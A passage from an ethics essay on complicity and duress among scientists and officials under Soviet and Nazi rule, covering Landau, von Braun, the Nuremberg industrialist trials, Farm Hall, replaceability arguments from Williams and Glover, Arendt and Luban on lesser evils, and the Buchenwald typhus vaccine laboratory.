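There is good reason to be cautious about this report, because it rests on hidden microphones and on informers, who had an interest in hearing something worth passing on. "As little as possible" is the KGB's paraphrase, and nobody has verified the English translation. Landau also varied what he said according to his listener. In the summer of 1953 he criticised the party leadership to some informers and later told another that he had been wrong. Still, the KGB was not trying to excuse him, and he could hardly have been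 preparing a defence for use after the Soviet government fell, which happened more than twenty years after his death.

### How much is the minimum?

Landau does not seem to have done as little as possible. In *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Kiselev (2008) used the archives of the directorate in charge of the bomb and found that Landau had made an important contribution to reactor theory and to the calculations for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs.

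*Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), a blog post, reprints an account of the hydrogen bomb calculations from a biography of Andrei Sakharov, who devised the bomb's layered design. The calculations would have taken years with existing methods, and the government wanted them in months. Landau's group invented a new method and, while doing so, found that tiny errors in a calculation with many small steps can grow until the answer has nothing to do with the physics, however carefully each step is done. The new method kept these errors from growing.

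A second group, led by the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov, was doing the same calculations as a safeguard and denied that the problem existed. After several days of argument, the general in charge of weapons development ordered Tikhonov's group to adopt the new method.

If Landau had wanted to delay the bomb, he could have tried to do so here by letting his group accept Tikhonov's view. Both groups might then have produced worthless figures without anyone noticing for some time. But the mistake would probably have been discovered eventually, and Landau could not expect the police, who still listed him as a political criminal, to treat it as an honest one. Doing the calculation properly may therefore have been his safest choice.

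"As little as possible" could also have meant accepting few assignments rather than doing them badly. The KGB observed that Landau carried out specific tasks in good faith. Even a few assignments could matter a great deal when done by someone of his ability, so we cannot judge how willing he was from the size of his contribution.

Landau's behaviour after Stalin's death in March 1953 is more informative. According to Russian Life (2009), he left the project at once and said that he could now do so without fear. The KGB describes a more gradual exit. In March 1955 Avraami Zavenyagin, who ran the nuclear programme, called him in to discuss more classified work. Landau talked his way out of it. He agreed to occasional consultations because he felt he could not refuse, then told an informer that there would not be any.

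The KGB thought Landau wanted to leave classified work partly so that he could travel abroad. That would weaken the case that he objected on moral grounds, but it hardly affects the case that he was complying rather than endorsing the work. Whatever his motive, he gave up the work when it became safe to do so, as he had said he would.

### Von Braun's arrest

The Gestapo arrested Wernher von Braun, the technical head of the German army's rocket programme, in March 1944. Informers had reported that he and some colleagues said the war would end badly and that they would rather be building a spaceship. His military superior and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, secured his release within weeks because they needed him for the V-2 missile.

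After the war, Wernher von Braun's arrest became his best evidence that he had never been a committed Nazi. It shows that the police distrusted him and that he cared more about space travel than about the war. But in the remarks that got him arrested, he did not object to firing missiles at London or to the way they were made. By the time of his arrest, prisoners from the Dora concentration camp were assembling the V-2 in tunnels under the Harz mountains. About 20,000 people died in Dora and its subcamps.

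Michael Neufeld, von Braun's biographer, drew attention to a letter that von Braun wrote to Albin Sawatzki, a manager at the tunnel factory, on 15 August 1944. Sawatzki had suggested using technically educated prisoners in a new workshop. Von Braun replied that he had gone to the Buchenwald camp himself to look for suitable men and had arranged their transfer with the commandant.

The idea was Sawatzki's, so von Braun did not initiate the whole scheme. He had also been in a Gestapo cell five months earlier, and fear may have led him to do more than he had to. But nothing in the letter suggests that anyone had ordered him to pick the prisoners in person. Fear of the Gestapo might explain why he kept building the missile, but it is a poor explanation for why he went to Buchenwald himself when he could have sent someone else.

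Charles Sadron, a French physicist among the prisoners, later recalled that von Braun had been courteous, expressed regret at finding him there, and invited him to work in his laboratory. Sadron flatly refused. Von Braun apologised and left with a smile, and Sadron heard afterwards that he had still tried to get him better conditions. Von Braun made use of the prisoners, but he apparently had no personal cruelty in him and didn't share the SS's hatred of them, which makes him harder to classify.

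In a 1947 statement to the US Army, Wernher von Braun said he had joined the Nazi party because refusing would have meant abandoning his life's work. He was probably right. But an engineer who joins a party in order to go on building missiles has endorsed the missiles, whatever he thinks of the party. Sergei Korolev, who asked to work on rockets while in prison, may have loved them just as much, but he had not given up his freedom for the chance to build them.

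### Three trials of industrialists

In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals at Nuremberg had to decide how much of what German businessmen had done was due to threats. The heads of the Flick, IG Farben and Krupp companies were accused of, among other things, using forced labourers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. They pleaded necessity, which in these cases meant much the same as duress. They argued that the state had set their production quotas and assigned the workers, and that anyone who refused risked severe punishment.

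The judges in the Flick case accepted that the secret police were always ready to punish people who obstructed the government's programme, and acquitted four of the six defendants on the labour charge. They convicted Friedrich Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger production quota for freight cars at one of the group's railway factories and then helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. The threat of punishment for missing a quota could not explain why the two men had sought a larger one.

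The IG Farben tribunal turned this into a general rule. A defendant could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order, had gone beyond what it required, or had acted on his own initiative. The judges convicted five men over the use of forced labour, mainly at the company's plant next to Auschwitz. They included Otto Ambros, a chemist who had helped to choose the site; Walther Dürrfeld, the engineer who ran the plant's construction; and Carl Krauch, who chaired the company's supervisory board. In July 1943 Krauch had written to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that he was pleased to hear Himmler might provide camp inmates for another synthetic materials plant, as he had at Auschwitz. People do write such things to powerful men out of fear, but the letter suggests that Krauch welcomed the use of forced labour and was not merely unable to refuse it.

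In the Krupp case, the judges considered what the defendants themselves had wanted. They held that a threat was no defence if it had not overpowered a man's will and he wanted the same thing as the people threatening him. Frankfurt made the same point about Jones two decades later. The judges found that the firm had wanted the labour and had gone looking for it. They also thought that the defendants had risked at most the loss of Alfried Krupp's factory and the others' jobs, which could not justify what had been done to the workers.

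The rule about initiative is easier for a court to apply than a test of state of mind, because a request for more prisoners leaves a letter in a file. But it works badly for people who were eager and never had to ask. Paul Hebert, one of the IG Farben judges, dissented for roughly this reason. He thought the company's whole managing board should have been convicted over forced labour because its members had willingly gone along with the programme, and he did not accept that the state had left them no choice.

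The rule can also be too harsh, because a dictatorship may punish people for lacking initiative. Soviet courts convicted engineers of "wrecking" when a project went badly, so someone who did only what his orders required might be accused of holding back. We therefore need to know what the authorities would have tolerated, which may have been much more or less than what they formally ordered.

### What the physicists said at Farm Hall

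From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of them had worked on uranium. Soon after they arrived, one asked whether there might be hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, laughed and said that the British were too old-fashioned for Gestapo methods.

On the evening of 6 August they learned that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker soon said he believed Germany had not built one because the physicists had not wanted to, "on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, replied that he did not believe this, although he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, told another colleague that it was absurd for Weizsäcker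 to say this. He said it might be true of Weizsäcker, but not of all of them.

Heisenberg's remarks were more ambiguous. He said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. But he also said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men to build a bomb. He seems to have meant that the project might have failed and that they would have had to answer for it.

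That night Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb had used roughly 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Eight days later, he gave his colleagues a much better estimate in a lecture. If he had secretly known the right answer during the war and kept it from the government, he would hardly have needed to work it out at Farm Hall. But a German army report of early 1942 had estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, so somebody in the project had come much closer.

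An earlier document is also awkward for Weizsäcker. In July 1940 he had reported to the army that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive. He may have changed his mind later, or he may have wanted to keep the army interested enough to exempt physicists from military service. But if he had held back on principle from the start, he would have had no reason to volunteer this.

Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had taken no part in the uranium project, described in a 1959 letter how the others had developed an agreed version of events over meals. In this version they had never really wanted a bomb. Weizsäcker led the discussions, and von Laue said he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

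The transcripts also have limitations. The British kept only selected passages, mostly in English translation, and reused the discs. The physicists did not know that anyone was listening, but they were already thinking about what the world would say, and they were still performing for each other. Hahn's and Bagge's objections are therefore particularly valuable, because both men rejected Weizsäcker's story even though it would have benefited them.

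The recordings give good grounds to reject the claim that the physicists as a group had refused on principle, though some may still have had private doubts. In 1942 the army concluded that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, and the government never ordered the physicists to build one. Their loyalties were therefore never fully tested, and we cannot know how many would have refused.

### Signs of endorsement, and how they mislead

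These cases suggest several things to look for in a person's record. None of them is reliable by itself.

Initiative is the most useful sign, for the reason the tribunals gave. But someone may take the initiative for reasons other than endorsement. Oskar Schindler saved more than a thousand Jewish camp prisoners by lobbying officials to let them work in his factory. Anyone who read only his requests might take him for another Krupp. He differed from Krupp in how he treated the prisoners and in how much of his own money he spent keeping them alive.

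Effort above the minimum is a less reliable sign of endorsement. Primo Levi, a chemist who was imprisoned at Auschwitz and worked at the IG Farben plant, wrote about Lorenzo, an Italian bricklayer there who smuggled him soup every day for months. Lorenzo hated the Germans and their war, but when they told him to build walls to protect against bombs, he built them straight and solid because he took pride in his trade. Scientists have this kind of pride too, and a difficult problem can absorb someone who hates what the solution is for.

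Effort is better evidence of endorsement when the people in charge cannot measure it. If a supervisor can count the drawings an engineer finishes each week, fear is enough to explain why she finishes them. If she stays up at night to fix a flaw nobody else would have found, fear explains much less, although she may simply have been unable to leave the problem alone.

Another sign is whether someone used a safe chance to withdraw. Suppose that 12 of the 30 objectors among the 100 scientists asked for a transfer to harmless work, as did 3 of the other 70, who wanted to live nearer their families. Then 12 of the 15 who asked, or 80%, were objectors, which makes asking far better evidence of objection than a claim made after the war. But 18 of the 85 who did not ask also objected, so not asking lowers the chance that a scientist objected only from 30% to about 21%. It would therefore be a mistake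 to treat silence as consent.

The chance to refuse or leave also has to look safe to the person who has it. Landau thought even a justified refusal needed careful handling, and someone less skilled at it might reasonably have said nothing. Others stay because leaving would expose a colleague. Some people leave for reasons that have little to do with conscience. Kapitsa, for example, left the bomb project over how Beria was running it.

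The closest thing to a test of whether people would have done the work without pressure is what they do once the pressure lifts. Landau stopped working on weapons. Von Braun went to the United States and built missiles for its army, though its government would not have imprisoned him for refusing. His choice makes it hard to believe that only the Gestapo had kept him working on missiles, although it doesn't show that he had believed in Hitler.

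However, people and their circumstances change, so a later refusal may not show what someone believed earlier. In April 1957 eighteen West German scientists, including Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, publicly declared that they would take no part in making or testing nuclear weapons. The declaration is good evidence of what they believed that year, but it does not prove how they had felt during the war. By 1957 they had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and they risked little by refusing a democratic government.

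Observers can also mistake compliance for endorsement. A prisoner who stays on as a civilian after his release, as Kerber did at his aircraft bureau, may have come to like the work. But he may also have a criminal record that makes every other employer afraid to hire him, so that he is still under pressure to stay.

### When compliance turns into belief

People who start out unwilling can come to endorse the work they are doing.

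Sakharov turned down invitations to join the nuclear programme in 1946 and 1947. In 1948 the government assigned him to a group working on the hydrogen bomb without asking him. He wrote in his memoirs that he had no real choice about joining, but that the energy and concentration he brought to the work were his own. He came to think the bomb was necessary for peace, and he was deeply upset when Stalin died. Looking back, he thought he had needed "to create an illusory world, to justify myself" because he had put so much of himself into the cause. By 1953 Sakharov believed in that cause, while Landau, who worked on the same bomb under the same government, was looking for a way out.

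An experiment by the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, published in 1959, suggests one way compliance can turn into endorsement. Students spent an hour on boring tasks, such as turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later the students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. Those paid $20 gave an average rating of −0.05, close to the −0.45 of students who had not been asked to lie, while those paid $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas the students paid $1 felt uncomfortable about lying and reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

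If this explanation is right, a severe threat should leave private opinions fairly intact, because a prisoner knows why he is working. Mild pressure would be more likely to change them. Someone who stays at a weapons laboratory for a slightly better flat has a reason to persuade herself that the weapons are good, because the flat alone does not seem enough to justify staying.

A related experiment published in 2024 complicates this. Nearly 5,000 students at 39 laboratories wrote essays in favour of something most of them opposed. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, but they moved about as much when the experimenters had simply told them to write it as when they had felt free to decline. So coerced people may change their opinions as well. But an essay takes a few minutes, and we should be careful about drawing conclusions from it about ten years in a secret city.

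After enough time, someone who joined unwillingly but came to believe in the work behaves just like someone who volunteered. Both take the initiative, work late and turn down offers to leave. Only their early records can distinguish them, which is why Sakharov's two refusals matter so much.

It also makes blame harder to assign. By the Krupp judges' test, a convert has no excuse, since he now wants what the state wants. That seems too strict if the threat changed his mind. Suppose Nadia, the missile engineer in the earlier example, began work because she feared the camp and believes ten years later that her missiles keep the peace. It would be unfair to judge her as though she had volunteered. The police put her in a position where believing in the missiles was the easiest way to live with herself, so they are partly to blame for the belief.

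But she bears some responsibility for the belief. Over ten years she has had many occasions to ask herself whether it was true or just comfortable, and nobody could punish her for asking privately. If she hears that the government has used the missiles on a city and carries on as before, fear no longer explains much of what she does. Sakharov shows that someone inside the system can revise this kind of belief. In 1957, while he was still designing bombs, he began to calculate how many people the fallout from nuclear tests would eventually kill, and he spent the next several years trying to persuade the Soviet leadership to stop the tests.

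## Does it matter that someone else would do the work, or do it worse?

A missile engineer who believes in her work and a prisoner who hates his can both argue that the missile would have flown without them. This defence doesn't depend on their motives, or on whether they were free to resign or worked under threat.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known test of whether it matters that someone else would do the work, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and no job. In the version in Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, George's wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to find him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he is against chemical warfare. The older man doesn't much like it either, but he points out that the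 laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

Nobody is threatening George. Jobs are scarce, but not because anyone is punishing him for refusing, so he is not trapped and cannot plead duress.

The older chemist makes two arguments. The replaceability argument is that refusing would change nothing because the work will go ahead anyway. The lesser-evil argument is that accepting the post would make things better because George would do less harm in it than his rival. People often conflate the two, but they cannot both be true of the same refusal, because if the rival would do more harm, George's refusal would make things worse.

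The replaceability and lesser-evil arguments also need different evidence. To show that he is replaceable, George only needs to know that another competent chemist wants the post. The lesser-evil argument requires him to know what that chemist would do in the post, and then to do less himself. If it succeeds, it justifies taking the job. Replaceability shows at most that refusing would be useless, not that the work is permissible.

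### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975, cited here from the 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) begins with a case much like George's. A scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover accepts that someone else would.

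In Glover's most famous example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week they feel uneasy about doing it again. Then they notice that every plate holds 100 beans, and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, which leaves the villagers just as hungry as they were the week before. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's description of the bandits leaving, "pleased to have done no harm".

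Glover concludes that the bandits have miscalculated. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, his Principle of Divisibility counts an unnoticeable harm as a fraction of the noticeable harm it helps to cause, not as zero. The bandits took 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for 100, or one person's lunch.

This is a good reply to an engineer who says that her part in a weapon is too small to matter. If 1,000 people of roughly equal importance build a missile that kills 500, she can't treat her share of the deaths as zero. But it doesn't answer the scientist who says he is replaceable, because dividing up the harm doesn't show whether his refusal would have spared anyone. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean, unless a new recruit takes his place and the villagers lose everything.

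When a scientist says that someone else would do the work, people often answer by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains, this question shifts attention from the effects of his own act to the effects of everyone acting that way. If every scientist refused, there would be no weapon. He can reply that the others will not refuse, and that his decision will not change theirs. Kagan (2011) describes why such cases trouble even people who judge acts entirely by their results. The outcome is bad if enough people take part, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do.

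A refusal may reduce a country's weapons research even if someone else fills the post the same day. George's rival may come from another weapons laboratory, which then has a vacancy of its own. Suppose that 100 chemists in the country, including George, could do this work, and that the laboratories have 95 posts. The first five refusals leave every post filled, but each refusal after that leaves one more empty. George does not know how many others will refuse. If every number from zero to nine seems equally likely to him, there is a 50% chance that his own refusal will leave a post empty somewhere, though perhaps not the one he turned down.

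### Why did you do it?

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a collective wrong if they intentionally took part in it, even if their own part made no difference to the result (summarised in a note in Luban, *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, 2021). By Kutz's principle, a bandit is accountable because he joined the raid, whether or not a substitute was waiting. By the same principle, if George takes the job, he is accountable for what the laboratory does with his help, while the rival who would have taken it has done nothing.

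Luban says that we may or may not excuse someone because another person would have done the same thing, but we cannot deny that he caused it: "Somebody did it, and it was him."

Kutz's principle is more useful for deciding who is accountable for a project than for deciding how much each person is to blame. A cook in a weapons institute's canteen might be taking part intentionally, as the person designing the warhead is. To distinguish them, we have to look again at what each contributed. Kutz allows that some participants call for a different response, such as those who didn't know exactly what the wrong was or who would have preferred part of the plan to fail. But according to Luban, Kutz does not discuss people who take part to reduce the harm from inside. The principle also applies to prisoners such as the inmates of Bureau No. 29, who were accountable for the bomber they designed because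 they meant to design it, although the threat to them may have excused them.

Arendt accepts that the defendants in the postwar trials were telling the truth when they said that somebody else could and would have done their jobs, because a bureaucracy cannot run unless it can replace each of its members. In her view, Hitler was the only irreplaceable man in the Third Reich. But a court tries a person, not a system, so the judges rule out the defendant's replaceability as immaterial. They ask whether he committed the crime and why. The court can consider the system only as part of the circumstances, much as it takes a thief's poverty into account without treating it as an excuse.

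Her point also holds outside the courtroom, because "somebody else would have done it" is not a reason for doing anything. George would take a job in a weapons laboratory for the salary. Knowing that another chemist wanted the job would make him feel better about taking it, but it would not be his reason.

### How long would a refusal delay the work?

Replaceability is a matter of degree. A project may replace one person in a week and another only after a year of trying. In a hypothetical case, a government has almost finished a new chemical weapon. Once it is in service, there is a 1% chance each year that the government will use it in an attack that kills 2,400 people, which means 24 expected deaths a year, or two a month. The danger will end in ten years, when a treaty obliges the government to destroy its stocks. Without any delay, the weapon would cause 240 expected deaths in total,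 and each month of delay would prevent two of them.

| Who refuses | Effect on the project | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A technician with many qualified replacements | No delay | 0 |
| A chemist whose successor has to learn the work | One month's delay | 2 |
| One of three people in the country who understand the process | Nine months' delay | 18 |
| The only person who understands it | A one-in-four chance that the project fails, and otherwise nine months' delay | 73.5 |

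In the last row, a one-in-four chance of preventing all 240 deaths amounts to 60 deaths prevented on average, and a three-in-four chance of preventing 18 amounts to 13.5.

The technician can truthfully say that her refusal would change nothing. The chemist in the second row is replaceable in the ordinary sense, since someone else would have her job within weeks, but her refusal would still achieve something. The two specialists can hardly use this defence, though some people in their position probably try to, because it is comfortable to think that their own part is small. An engineer who asks for a rise on the grounds that she is very hard to replace should not excuse her work to everyone else by claiming that she is easy to replace.

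Delay saves lives in this example only because the danger ends on a fixed date. If the weapon would instead stay in service for ten years after it was finished, a nine-month delay would only postpone the same deaths by nine months. The end of a war is sometimes such a date. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, weeks before Japan surrendered. If someone's refusal had delayed the test by a year, the bomb might never have been used in that war, although the fighting might have lasted longer.

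George can know little about whether it would be better to refuse, because by the same arithmetic the answer depends on a difference of a few weeks between the working speeds of two young chemists, neither of whom has started. Suppose his refusal would delay the laboratory by a month while it recruited his rival. If the rival then finished the work two months faster than George would have, the weapon would enter service a month earlier, causing two more expected deaths. If the rival were only two weeks faster, the weapon would enter service about two weeks later, and the refusal would prevent one expected death.

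Landau's expertise was rare. If he had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, someone else would certainly have taken his place, but that person might not have noticed for some time the growing errors that Landau's group found in the calculations. He therefore could not easily argue that his refusal would change nothing. But his talent also gave the state more reason to pressure him, so the specialists who are hardest to replace may also have the strongest plea of duress.

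### Replaceable and under threat

Being replaceable can also strengthen a plea of duress, because how much we can expect someone to suffer rather than do the work depends partly on what the suffering would achieve. It is hard to demand that Korolev go back to the mines if the Tu-2 would have flown without him. Judge Cassese made a similar allowance for soldiers whose victims were certain to die whatever the soldiers did.

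George faces no such threat, so his being replaceable cannot strengthen one. Refusing would cost him a salary, which matters to a poor family, but he might eventually earn one somewhere else.

This also helps with the worry that if replaceability excuses every engineer in a bureau, nobody is responsible for the bomber. In a prison bureau, the threat excuses the engineers, and the people who made it are still responsible. In a firm whose employees are all free to leave, nobody is in the jailer's position. If we excused each employee for being replaceable, perhaps only the directors would be left to answer for the weapon, and they could say that other directors would have done the same.

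### Choosing the lesser evil

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* notes that Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and that he thought something was wrong with a theory that made the question so easy. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) describes two of his objections. One is that utilitarianism makes us responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George refuses and the rival builds a worse weapon, a utilitarian would count that against George. The other, which mattered more to Williams, is that a person cannot think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity. George would have to drop his opposition to chemical warfare, one of the convictions he lives by, as soon as someone else's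 plans made it inconvenient.

These are good reasons to let George refuse, but they don't show that he would be wrong to accept. If taking the job would clearly save many lives, it would be odd to insist that he stay out of the work to keep himself blameless.

George would also face a practical difficulty, because the whole benefit of hiring him comes from his being less effective than his rival. He loses his justification for taking the job if he does it well, but if he does it badly enough to matter, the laboratory may notice and hire the rival after all. He needs a way to slow the research without anyone noticing, and a new recruit is unlikely to have one.

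Arendt had heard many former officials claim that they stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things, and accuse those who left of caring only about their own souls. She replied that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also argued that totalitarian governments deliberately use the acceptance of lesser evils to get officials and the public used to accepting evil as such. The murder of the Jews followed a long, gradual series of measures against them. People accepted each one on the argument that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

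The danger she describes comes from comparing each measure only with the next harsher one. An official who would never have agreed to deport people may agree to register them because the alternative is to expel them from their homes. The following year he agrees to the expulsion because the alternative is deportation. He has chosen the milder option each time, yet he ends up helping with something he would have refused at the start.

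Arendt allowed that staying might have made political sense if the people who stayed had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. But she objected that the people who used the argument to justify staying were usually civil servants, not conspirators, and that the regime could not have survived without their expert knowledge.

### Two lawyers in the Nazi state

Luban set out to test Arendt's view against the cases of two lawyers who stayed in government posts under Hitler and had some claim to have saved lives. Neither could have pleaded duress, since both could have left, although one of them would have been out of work if he had resigned.

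Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In September 1935 his superiors sent him to Nuremberg to help draft the laws that took away the citizenship of German Jews and banned them from marrying other Germans. The party's radicals wanted the laws to cover anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent. Lösener argued for the narrowest definition he could get, and the final one covered mainly people with at least three Jewish grandparents. He later claimed that this work had protected as many as 100,000 people of mixed descent from the laws, and that he had saved 20,000 Jews with non-Jewish spouses by persuading Himmler not to deport them.

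In return, Lösener gave the regime his skill as a lawyer, drafting decrees to put the laws into effect and writing an official commentary on them. Even after the war he maintained that the laws had helped Jews by making their position clear. Luban calls this self-deception, because laws that made racism official were bound to prepare the public for something more extreme. Lösener also drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of everyone with two Jewish grandparents. He said afterwards that he had been trying to save them from being killed, and that he had first made sure that sterilising so many people was technically impossible.

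Luban believes that Lösener probably saved a great many people, but he doubts the figures. Lösener counted people on paper, and being of mixed descent did not guarantee anyone's safety. Himmler may also have had his own reasons for sparing the couples. Lösener was sure that a fanatic would have replaced him, but his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was partly on his side and might have chosen someone similar. Lösener also held the post for about ten years and tried to protect people only now and then. His memoir does not describe what he did the rest of the time, and much of that work was probably harmful.

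Count Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start and never joined the party. In 1939 he became an adviser on international law to the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, and he spent the next few years trying to make the army obey that law. He often failed, and in 1942 he could not stop Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos. But in September 1941 he blocked a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed. In 1943 he delayed the conscription of Dutch, Belgian and French workers, and was glad to have given hundreds of thousands of people ten more days of normal life.

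The two men's work overlapped in November 1941, when Moltke attended a meeting about a new decree under the Nuremberg Laws that would strip German Jews living abroad, including those the government had deported, of their nationality. All the ministers had approved it. Moltke alone opposed it, against 24 others, and got it stopped temporarily, but the government issued it on 25 November, less than three weeks later.

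Moltke gave the regime less support than Lösener did, but he still gave it some. He worked for the Abwehr, which helped to fight the war, and his family name was one of the most famous in the German army. Fritz Reck, a conservative who hated the Nazis, wrote in his secret diary in July 1944 that Moltke and men like him had provided cover for the regime's crimes for years. Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. Luban thinks the accusation was unjust, but he admits that if Reck could take Moltke for a supporter, less well-informed Germans could too. Moltke was already in custody when Reck wrote the entry, and the regime executed him in January 1945 after the Gestapo uncovered a group he had organised to plan for Germany after Hitler.

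Luban judges Moltke and Lösener partly by Lepora and Goodin's formula, and finds that Moltke contributed nothing directly to the army's crimes. Lösener both contributed to the persecution and reduced it, and Luban insists that the contribution and the reduction do not cancel out.

He concludes that Arendt was wrong. Both men stayed for years without losing their moral judgement, and both did good they could not have done from outside. But he defends only those who keep resisting and whose allies, or at least silent sympathisers, give them room to do so. An official without that room should leave, because he is taking part in a wrong he cannot reduce.

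He also warns against what James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called "the effectiveness trap", in which someone keeps quiet about one policy to preserve his influence over the next, and may go on doing so until he leaves. Moltke often avoided this by objecting openly, even when everyone else in the room disagreed. Lösener offered only practical arguments, for example that a wide definition of a Jew would turn too many German families against the government. He may have been right that an appeal to pity would have ended his influence at once.

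Luban has shown that it is possible to stay and do good, but Arendt was describing what usually happens. Luban's two examples cannot settle that, because he chose men who had achieved something by staying, and he says himself that they were not typical. Lösener is also a doubtful example for Luban's argument. He began by trying to protect people of mixed descent and later drafted a proposal to sterilise many of them, so he looks much like Arendt's official, even if he privately hoped that nobody could carry the proposal out. Just before Christmas 1941, he learned that the Germans had murdered deported Jews near Riga. He then asked for a transfer, but kept doing the job for the fifteen months the transfer took.

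### The vaccine laboratory at Buchenwald

Lösener tried to make a harmful product milder. Some prisoners at Buchenwald went further and, by their own account, made a product that did not work.

Gavi's *Vaccine subterfuge* reports 40,000 cases of typhus among German soldiers on the eastern front in 1942, more than a tenth of them fatal. The SS set up a laboratory in Block 50 of the Buchenwald concentration camp, where prisoners made a vaccine from infected rabbits. In December 1943 the SS sent them Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish bacteriologist who had already worked on a typhus vaccine in the Lvov ghetto. Conditions in the laboratory were far better than elsewhere in the camp. According to Löwy's *Typhus in Buchenwald* (2020), the prisoners could borrow books from a university library and eat the rabbits after sterilising them, but the SS could have killed them at any time.

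Fleck later said he realised on arriving that the germ in the rabbits' lungs was not typhus. He told the other prisoners, and together they decided to keep quiet. They sent large quantities of the worthless vaccine to the army. They also made a small amount that worked, which they used for the control tests and gave to fellow prisoners. The SS doctor in charge, Erwin Ding-Schuler, did not understand the process well enough to notice.

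Several former prisoners confirmed the sabotage but did not all credit the same person. Eugen Kogon, who was Ding-Schuler's secretary and a leader of the camp resistance, said Fleck played a central part. According to a biographical note to Ciepielowski's *Typhus experiments on humans at Buchenwald*, Marian Ciepielowski, a Polish doctor in the same block, is best known for sabotaging the unit. Popular accounts tend to make Fleck the hero. Science News' *‘Fantastic Lab’ recounts battle against typhus, Nazis* calls him "a master of sabotage".

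Eva Hedfors disputes this picture in *Medical Science in the Light of the Holocaust* (Hedfors, 2008). In the neighbouring Block 46, Ding-Schuler's staff deliberately infected prisoners with typhus, and nearly all of them died. Hedfors argues that the SS brought Fleck to Buchenwald to test these prisoners' blood, and that he was directly involved in the experiments.

She relied partly on Alfred Balachowsky, a French entomologist who had also worked in Block 50. In a 1950 book, Balachowsky said that Fleck had told Ding-Schuler in July 1944 about an unusual pattern he thought he had seen in blood tests. Ding-Schuler asked for permission to investigate and had twenty more prisoners infected, nineteen of whom died.

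Löwy finds little support for Hedfors's case. Hedfors cited a 1946 paper in which Fleck compared blood from healthy and infected people, but Fleck could have obtained both kinds at Auschwitz, where he worked in a laboratory that did routine tests. A large group of Fleck scholars also published a rebuttal. Weisz (2010) later joined the debate in *Dr Fleck Fighting Fleck Typhus*, commenting on Fleck's earlier vaccine work.

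Fleck answered Balachowsky in 1958. He said that serologists already knew about the pattern, and that it was so rare that no expert would have looked for it in a group of twenty. He didn't remember mentioning it to Ding-Schuler but could not rule it out, because the prisoners had had many dangerous conversations with the SS. He suspected that Balachowsky bore him a grudge. Fleck had once rejected a batch of vaccine that Balachowsky had made, and Balachowsky's diary, which Fleck could not have seen, confirms the incident.

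However, Fleck's statements conflict. In 1945 he said that he had received numbered blood samples from the people infected in Block 46, and that when a patient's samples stopped, he had known the patient was dead. In 1958 he said that a French prisoner had been responsible for those tests. Löwy suggests several explanations, including that Fleck feared making the accusation look worse, or that he had gradually forgotten the parts of his survival that troubled him most. She thinks historians may never establish what happened.

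Our judgment of Fleck depends a good deal on which accusation we consider. If he tested the samples, he was doing a routine job that any competent technician could have done, under threat of death and with his teenage son working in the same laboratory. The tests confirmed infections that other people had already caused. In that case he has about as strong an excuse as anyone in this report, and the fact that others could have done the job strengthens it. If he volunteered the observation about blood tests, the threat excuses him less, since nobody had required him to suggest anything, though a careless remark to a murderer is still very different from proposing an experiment.

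If the sabotage happened as the prisoners described it, it needs no excuse, although some soldiers who trusted the vaccine may have died of typhus. The prisoners could argue that they had no safer way to resist the regime that was murdering them, and that these soldiers were fighting for it.

### When staying can be defended

People who say they are staying to prevent something worse should be able to say what it is. Moltke could point to hostages and prisoners of war. "Keeping the extremists out" is too vague, because an official can believe he is doing that for ten years without preventing anything. The harm he prevents also has to be greater than the harm he does by staying, including what his presence leads other people to accept.

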